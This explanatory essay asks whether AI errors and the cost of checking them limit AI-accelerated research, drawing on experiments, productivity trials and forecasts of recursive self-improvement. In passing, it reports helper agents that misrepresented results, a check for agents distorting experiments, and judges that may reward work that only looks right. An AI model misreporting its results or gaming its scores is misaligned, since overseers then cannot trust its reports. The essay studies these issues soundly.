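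Lijo tested what happens when an AI reviewer trusts drafts too much. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs, and about 30% of the drafts contained a planted wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, but when Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only when it didn't look up such a line. The test covered one model and planted errors, and the reviewer's instructions stated the costs of checking and of missing an error.

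Lijo reanalyses a field experiment with management consultants that shows a similar pattern. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little reason to check because nothing important depended on the answer. The published data fit both explanations.

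Measuring the error rate also takes work. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a user has to check 352 drafts from the same kind of task and find no errors. An AI company could do this for a routine task it repeats thousands of times, but it is much harder for research, where few questions come up 352 times in a comparable form.

### Errors over a long chain

Research usually involves many steps that depend on one another, so a small error rate at each step can become a large one for the whole project. If each step is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance that all *N* steps are correct is *p*^*N*.

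| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates how often a person would have to check a chain like this to keep it on course. For each stretch between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being free of errors, the person must check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, or every 223 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. At either level of reliability, a project twice as long needs twice as many checks. But a tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the number of checks by about nine-tenths, so better models still save a great deal of human time.

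*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from a mistake, and one mistake may make others more likely. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes before they do any damage, its effective reliability is 99.5% per step, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%.

Studies of actual agents have found both worse and better performance on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found worse performance, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovering from an error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of dependent requests to software services, found better performance. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments done one at a time, which predicts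 a success rate of about 35% over a chain of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which skipped some intermediate checks when segments were chained.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that a long chain of steps need not fail. Its system solved a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of discs grew. The system handled each move separately, generating several answers and choosing between them by vote to filter out mistakes. However, the puzzle's rules determine each correct move, and this is rarely true of steps in a research project.

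An agent has to detect an error to recover from it, and hallucinations are harder to detect than most errors. A crashed program gives the agent an error message to act on, but a plausible false number produces no message, so the agent may base its next fifty steps on it.

### One bad paper in a hundred

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the Rutgers University mathematician Kontorovich argues that even a very low error rate can leave AI results unusable. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct. Nobody knows which one is wrong, so a mathematician who wants to build on any of them has to check it first. If checking a paper takes a day, one day's output would take a mathematician 100 working days to check, and 99 of those days would go to correct papers. The mathematician may still miss the one serious error if it is subtle.

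Human mathematicians also publish mistakes, perhaps in more than one paper in a hundred. Kontorovich accepts this, but replies that readers can judge which human papers to trust by the quality of the exposition, how the author handles unusual cases and whether the claims fit with known results. These clues don't help readers tell good papers from bad when the same system writes all of them in the same style. Kontorovich would rather have ten papers a year, each with a computer-checked proof, than 100 unchecked papers a day.

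This argument is convincing for mathematics, where a single false step can invalidate everything that follows. Kontorovich goes further and claims that any error rate above zero, even 0.001%, makes the tool unusable. Lijo's model contradicts this. In Lijo's example, a 1% error rate is only just high enough to make checking worthwhile, and at 0.001% accepting the rare mistake is better. A mathematician might consider a false theorem much more harmful than the mistakes in that example, but that would lower the threshold for checking without removing it. Some false results also do less damage in AI research than in mathematics. A false claim that one training recipe is slightly better than another wastes computing power, but it doesn't invalidate every later experiment.

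### New work that is hard to check

In Liang's model, the work left to humans when AI does the rest has four parts: specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting mistakes and dividing the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Liang calls a decision novel if the agent can't infer what the person would want from what it already knows. Each novel decision needs human input, and the amount of output to check also grows with the task.

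Routine work with an automatic test, such as fixing an ordinary bug, needs almost no human effort. A person has to read a routine report, because no test can show that it is right. On novel work that can be tested, such as a new algorithm with a set of test cases, the agent can correct many of its own mistakes once a person has specified the goal. Frontier research needs the most human effort, because a person has to specify it and check it.

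Liang simulated the human effort needed when working with an AI agent, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. The simulated agent got 95% of routine decisions right and 30% of novel ones. When a tenth of the decisions were novel, the task took about 0.4 units of human effort per decision. When four-fifths were novel, it took about 2 units, with more than half of that spent correcting mistakes. When 30% were novel, a more capable agent cut the effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units. But in every case, a task twice as large took about twice as much human effort. Liang chose all the inputs, so the simulation shows how the model behaves but doesn't measure real research.

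For AI research, this implies an uneven speed-up. Liang expects agents to automate routine engineering, such as tuning settings and making code faster, but not the invention of new architectures and training methods. If 90% of the work were routine and AI made it instant, the remaining 10% would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold, which is still a very large gain. The novel mathematical results that Clark cited are only a partial counterexample, because a program can check them.

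The model also assumes that people still set the goals and that agents don't learn during a task. Liang thinks the prediction is most likely to fail if agents do learn on the job, since an agent that learned from each correction would need fewer as the work went on. The argument also sets no limit on how fast an AI could work without people. Liang allows that a system that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher could reach a year's worth of successive insights in a few days. Human effort would then no longer be the limit, and progress would depend on whether the system could reliably judge its own results.

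### The pressure to use unchecked output

People may check AI output less if checking is slow and expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this by comparing two costs. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on the checker's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show up. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years. In AI research, a bug that stops the code shows up at once, while a poor choice of training data may show up only after a large model has finished training.

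Some tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone", and they expect it to grow because computing power can expand much faster than the supply of experts. Automation may even reduce that supply, because junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work. A company that gives all of this work to AI may later have fewer people who can check it.

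A company may have financial reasons to use unchecked output. Suppose checking a batch of results costs $100,000 and would prevent an expected $300,000 of damage. If three-quarters of the damage would fall on other people, skipping the check saves the company $100,000 and costs it only $75,000, while society loses a net $200,000. Competitors that skip the check can also offer the same service at a lower price.

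This incentive is probably weaker inside an AI laboratory than in the market for AI products. A laboratory that believes its false results wastes its own computing power, so it has a direct interest in finding them. But a researcher or team that gets credit for a quick result may not be the one that pays for the failed training run. Catalini and colleagues offer a theoretical model and do not measure how much unchecked output companies use.

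The incentive is stronger in published research, where authors gain from a paper and unpaid reviewers do much of the checking. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers write *k* times as many manuscripts and the reviewers' total time stays the same, each manuscript gets about 1/*k* as much attention. Achim adds that writing a convincing paper used to take enough effort to deter some weak researchers, and that AI makes it easier for them to imitate strong ones. Reviewers therefore also have fewer clues about which papers deserve their time.

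### Checking only what matters

The main reply to all these arguments is that people don't need to check every output in full. Lijo's model implies this for mistakes that do little harm and for very reliable models. Catalini and colleagues also consider it inevitable that people will check samples instead of everything. A sample is a good way to estimate an error rate. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, checking 20 of them at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error. But the user still won't know which of the unchecked reports are wrong, so sampling can't replace checking a result that matters.

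Researchers can instead check only the results they intend to use. Suppose agents test 100 changes to a training recipe, only five of which help, and the agents' reports are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a change helps. About ten changes will appear to help. Checking only these takes a researcher about 4 hours, compared with 42 hours for all 100. With the times from the two-hour task above, the speed-up rises from 3 to nearly 7.

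These checks are essential because about half of the ten apparent improvements are false. Ninety-five of the changes are useless, so even a 5% error rate produces about as many false successes as real ones. At this error rate, agents will also wrongly report that one in twenty useful changes failed, and the researcher will miss those. Selective checking works less well if a single fault, such as an error in the scoring program, affects many of the reports, because most of the false results could then err in the same direction.

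Another option is to check the tool instead of each result. Lotz and Wenzel compare this with a laboratory analyser, which staff test against reference samples and then use without checking every reading. This works because the analyser always does the same job. A research agent gets a different task each time, so good results on past tasks are weaker evidence about the next one. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the parts that have a fixed job, such as a database search or an image-analysis program. A person would still have to check which parts the agent chose, what it fed into them and how it combined the results.

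## The case that other limits matter more

An agent that never makes a false statement can still choose a dull question, give up on a good idea too early or run out of computing power. Easy discoveries may also run out, for humans and AI alike. If these limits hold research back before hallucination does, eliminating hallucination or making checking faster would speed up AI research only slightly.

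### A test of research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgement in summer 2026 with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer or have seen it in training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

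This method avoids several weaknesses of the usual tests. Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out open-ended questions. Peer review covers them, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

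The team used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The other was how to raise an alarm when new data make the model TabPFN less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers. TabPFN makes predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model credits, further credits for GPUs and full web access. It could delegate work to helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

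The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that one would. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

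Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. After a handful of signals inside TabPFN failed to predict errors, the agent concluded in its paper that no such signal could work, which the grader called proof by example.

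The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own reviewing helper never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and its reasons were often the same ones the human graders later gave. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they rarely backtracked far enough. The TabPFN agent had ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.

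The other two failures were that the agents managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions over several days. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and the personality agent stopped after five of the about 42 hours of open exploration it had planned. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review.

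False results played very little part in this. In the logs, the team found five cases in which a helper agent had hallucinated or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. The team also found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make their conclusions look better. The papers would presumably have been just as weak without the helpers' false statements. Checking didn't use up resources the research needed either, since so much of the budget was left over.

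But there may be more than the five cases the team found, because an error that gets past the coordinating agent may also get past a person reading the logs. The TabPFN grader noticed that the paper's main text and appendix described two quite different detectors, so at least one description was probably wrong. The experiments also didn't adequately support the claim that no internal signal could work. That claim is a hallucination under the wide definition, but it came from poor reasoning rather than an invented number, and better judgement would have prevented it.

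The team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to see whether the scaffold or the model was to blame. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. The experiments were again too small, and the paper contributed nothing new. However, the agent did use a dataset whose data had really changed over time or place, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

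Two questions are a very small sample. The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task required a paper, so an agent had to write one even if it had nothing worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended. Much of it may be improving a well-defined score, which agents do far better.

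### Evidence that judgement is improving

Newer models have also come out since then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately measures one part of judgement, namely how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem. It splits the work between two agents so that a model can't get a high score just by being a good programmer. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results.

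The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to take the Researcher's place under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. They used the best human attempt as the standard.

A model's score, called its multiplier, measures how much computing it saves. If the best expert reaches a result after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

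The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Relative to the best expert, it has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore done more to shorten the time needed to reach a good result than to improve the result itself.

TasteVal also doesn't test for several problems seen in the shadow evaluations. The models didn't choose what to work on, and they could always see a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second version of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had worked on the easier version. But the drop is consistent with other evidence that agents do best when people have already defined success.

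A fixed program computed the scores, so a false report could do less damage than in ordinary research. The test therefore shows little about how well a model plans when some of its results are wrong. The transcripts give some reason for concern, because Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky run for a discovery. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

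None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. None of the human submissions contained a new component either, so the result is not clear evidence that models lack originality. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent something and get it working.

How much the missing parts matter depends on how often AI research has a clear score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers a critic who wrote that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel says that AI research already has many good measures. The first stage of training has an exact measure, which is how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For general ability, researchers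 could measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Jaffe and Sherburn, however, write that problems at the frontier rarely have such a clean measure.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, thinks how far AI can speed up research depends on whether the research has a measurable goal. In a discussion reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill contrasts such research with open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. The discussion's example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next word of a large body of text, and no existing score pointed to that choice. O'Neill and the two other researchers in the discussion still considered a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible.

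Anthropic tested whether models could choose a better next research step than a researcher had in ordinary working decisions, such as what to try when a training run keeps crashing. At moments where the researcher had taken an unproductive path, the best model did better than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51%. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

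Together, the two results suggest that people still choose better on the whole. If the 20% applies to the best model, researchers would have to be on an unproductive path more than two-thirds of the time for that model to beat them at more than half of all moments. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the verdicts depend on how a Claude model judged them. The test also starts after people have chosen the problem, so it doesn't cover the decision to drop a project, which the agents in the shadow evaluations handled worst.

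Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. Its own experience partly supports the view that checking is the tighter limit, since human code review became a new bottleneck as the company produced more code. But Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas than it has the capacity to pursue, and better checking alone wouldn't give it that capacity.

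### Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model, which takes chips as well as people. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing for ten experiments a week, and every idea needs one experiment. Ten times as many researchers would have ten times as many ideas, but the laboratory could still test only ten a week. Labour and computing are then perfect complements, because more of one is useless without more of the other. But the extra researchers might work out in advance which ideas will fail, or find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments. To the extent that they can, labour and computing are substitutes.

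Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for perfect complements and rises as one input becomes better at replacing the other. With computing *K* and labour *L* given equal weight, a standard formula for research output is:

output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows output when AI multiplies research labour but the number of chips stays the same. Output before the change is 1. The last two rows show output if false results waste half of the labour or half of the experiments.

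| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times the labour | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 times, half the labour wasted | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 100 times, half the experiments wasted | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 34 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double output. The damage from hallucination also depends on σ. If labour and computing are complements, a great deal of AI thinking can be worthless without much loss of output, but false results that send experiments in the wrong direction can cancel the entire gain. If they are substitutes, wasted experiments hardly matter, but wasted thinking reduces output by nearly half. Hallucination therefore still matters when chips are scarce, and a false result does the most harm when it influences the decision about what to run.

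In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices, because a company that keeps its costs down should use σ% more computing per employee if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year.

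Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On these figures the estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that the companies were replacing labour with computing. But the models were also growing, and what an experiment shows about a small model may not hold for one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

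If σ is above 1, as one estimate has it, better software alone might sustain an accelerating feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, as in the other estimate, this could happen only if progress would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data don't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company had always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which the second version is meant to track, and they accept that the estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price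 of computing differently.

How much researchers can learn from small experiments matters most. Eth and Davidson expect a shortage of computing to slow an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Such gains help less if companies use each one to train a more capable model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve research runs and training runs in the same proportion, so the number of experiments a company can run at full scale stays the same.

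Better judgement would ease the shortage more directly. A researcher who needs half as many hours to reach the same result in effect doubles the available computing, at least for experiments that run one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop would sustain itself for most published estimates of the value of better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop would sustain itself only for the upper half of those estimates, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend from small tasks on one GPU also holds for the largest training runs in the world.

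Replacing every human researcher with AI would not by itself remove the limit set by computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly leaves open whether a shortage of computing for experiments or training could stop the process.

### Ideas becoming harder to find

In the growth equations, progress slows even after full automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Progress has not visibly slowed so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the field also had more researchers and far more computing power each year, so the steady pace may show only that spending grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

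Eth and Davidson answer that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In their model, this means the feedback would outweigh the rising difficulty. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers, so if computing also contributed to the improvement, the return on labour is lower than it looks.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in a year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and computing for experiments quadruples. If the researchers account for the whole gain, efficiency doubles 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of 1. If labour and computing contribute equally, with a σ of 1, effort has grown 2.8 times and efficiency doubles only 1.06 times for each doubling of effort. An AI company running the loop with a fixed number of chips could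 increase only labour, so efficiency would double about 0.53 times for each doubling of labour, and progress would slow down.

False results also do more damage when improvements are harder to find. In the earlier example of 100 changes to a training recipe, five helped, and about half of the apparent improvements were false. If the easy gains are gone and only one change in 100 helps, the same 5% error rate means that 84% of the apparent improvements are false. An AI company would then need more reliable agents, or more checking, just to keep its results as reliable as before.

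### Ege Erdil's case for slower automation

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the better-known sceptics of a rapid take-off. Patel (2026) hosted a November discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AI gets so much more out of a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data that ten years of progress might take about six months.

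Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence, because the feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling out. The evidence so far fits about as well with a loop that speeds up research for a while and then runs short of computing power, data or good ideas. Erdil put the chance of the full scenario in the next three years at 10% to 20% and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

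Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected present weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly after that. One of these weaknesses is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. An automated research effort could work on this directly, so the shortage of data might be temporary. But this assumes that automated researchers would be good at the kind of problem where there is the least evidence that their judgement is good.

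Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields. That weakens the argument that a fixed supply of real data would soon stop an automated laboratory, but it doesn't show how much more researchers can get from the same supply through filtering and synthetic text.

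Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one called for serious planning. Erdil's forecast also seems to have moved closer. The first chapter of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean about 2055. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is about 15 years earlier, though AGI, or artificial general intelligence, may not mean quite the same thing as full automation.

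## Whether people who build AI get more done with AI

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are far apart, but both depend on how much AI already helps the people who build it. The feedback loop is already at work if engineers and researchers get much more done with AI even after correcting its mistakes, but it has barely begun if the corrections use up most of the time saved. Experiments can address this part of the dispute because it concerns people at work today. One of the first careful experiments found that AI made programmers slower without their noticing.

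### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. They listed real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured the time spent on tasks defined before the coin flip, whereas earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code changes, which AI can increase without any gain in useful work.

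Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, as economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

Unreliable output explains part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, so the task would still take 108 minutes without any review or cleanup. But the 9% leaves out the time spent writing prompts and waiting for code that the developer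 then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and starting again by hand.

The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had a lot of unwritten knowledge about them that the models lacked. The slowdown appeared larger on the kinds of task a developer knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models, and it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The developers also misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points, on work they had just finished. That error matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own gains.

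### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) reported in February, covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings correspond to speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

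METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

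Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. AI saves 26% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer submits only the first eight to a trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

The trial had also become harder to run. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but the trial offers only very weak evidence of how much.

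One alternative is to study records of people working with agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven METR staff ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these as upper bounds on the productivity gain because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to an agent.

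### What Anthropic reports about its staff

Most of the public evidence on people who build frontier models comes from their employers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Such shares don't measure how much more the staff got done, and they depend on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put an earlier share at about 50% of merged code, but closer to 90% when including scripts that are run once and discarded.

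Code merged per person is a closer measure of how much people who build AI get done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-estimates, but considers the overall claim plausible.

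The company's data on corrections suggest that bad output takes up less of its staff's time than it used to. The rate at which they correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions, though, and it may have counted work that only looked right as a success.

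### Doubts about asking people

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, criticises an earlier and smaller Anthropic survey. Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and relied on the answers to argue that the model could not automate research. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic described the survey, in its text, as a way of ruling a risk level in or out, and one table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up with the five people who had given higher answers, and one of them never directly answered the question.

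These flaws would tend to make a model look less capable, so they don't suggest that the larger poll's fourfold estimate is too high. But after its own trials, METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and this more general objection does apply to that poll.

METR has nevertheless run its own survey, with questions designed to reduce the problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and separately about the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Part of the gap probably comes from tasks that people would not have bothered to do without AI. If AI builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days, the speed-up is very large, but the dashboard may add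 little to the project.

Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative.

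METR's respondents gave lower estimates for value than for speed. If the fourfold estimate at Anthropic were reduced by the same proportion, it would fall to between 1.9 and 2.7. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic asked about output rather than speed and had already tried to exclude extra projects.

### A company that doubled its output

Records of what people produced avoid the problem of self-estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output, measured as pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer, rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

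AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and with that of coworkers in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 for users and non-users alike. Better models and automated reviewers may have contributed, but so may other changes at the company. The true effect of AI therefore lies between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The gain was much larger in newer code than in projects begun before 2022, where it was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That fits METR's finding that AI helped little in old and complicated projects.

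The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not go up either, as it should have if AI had filled the code with obvious faults.

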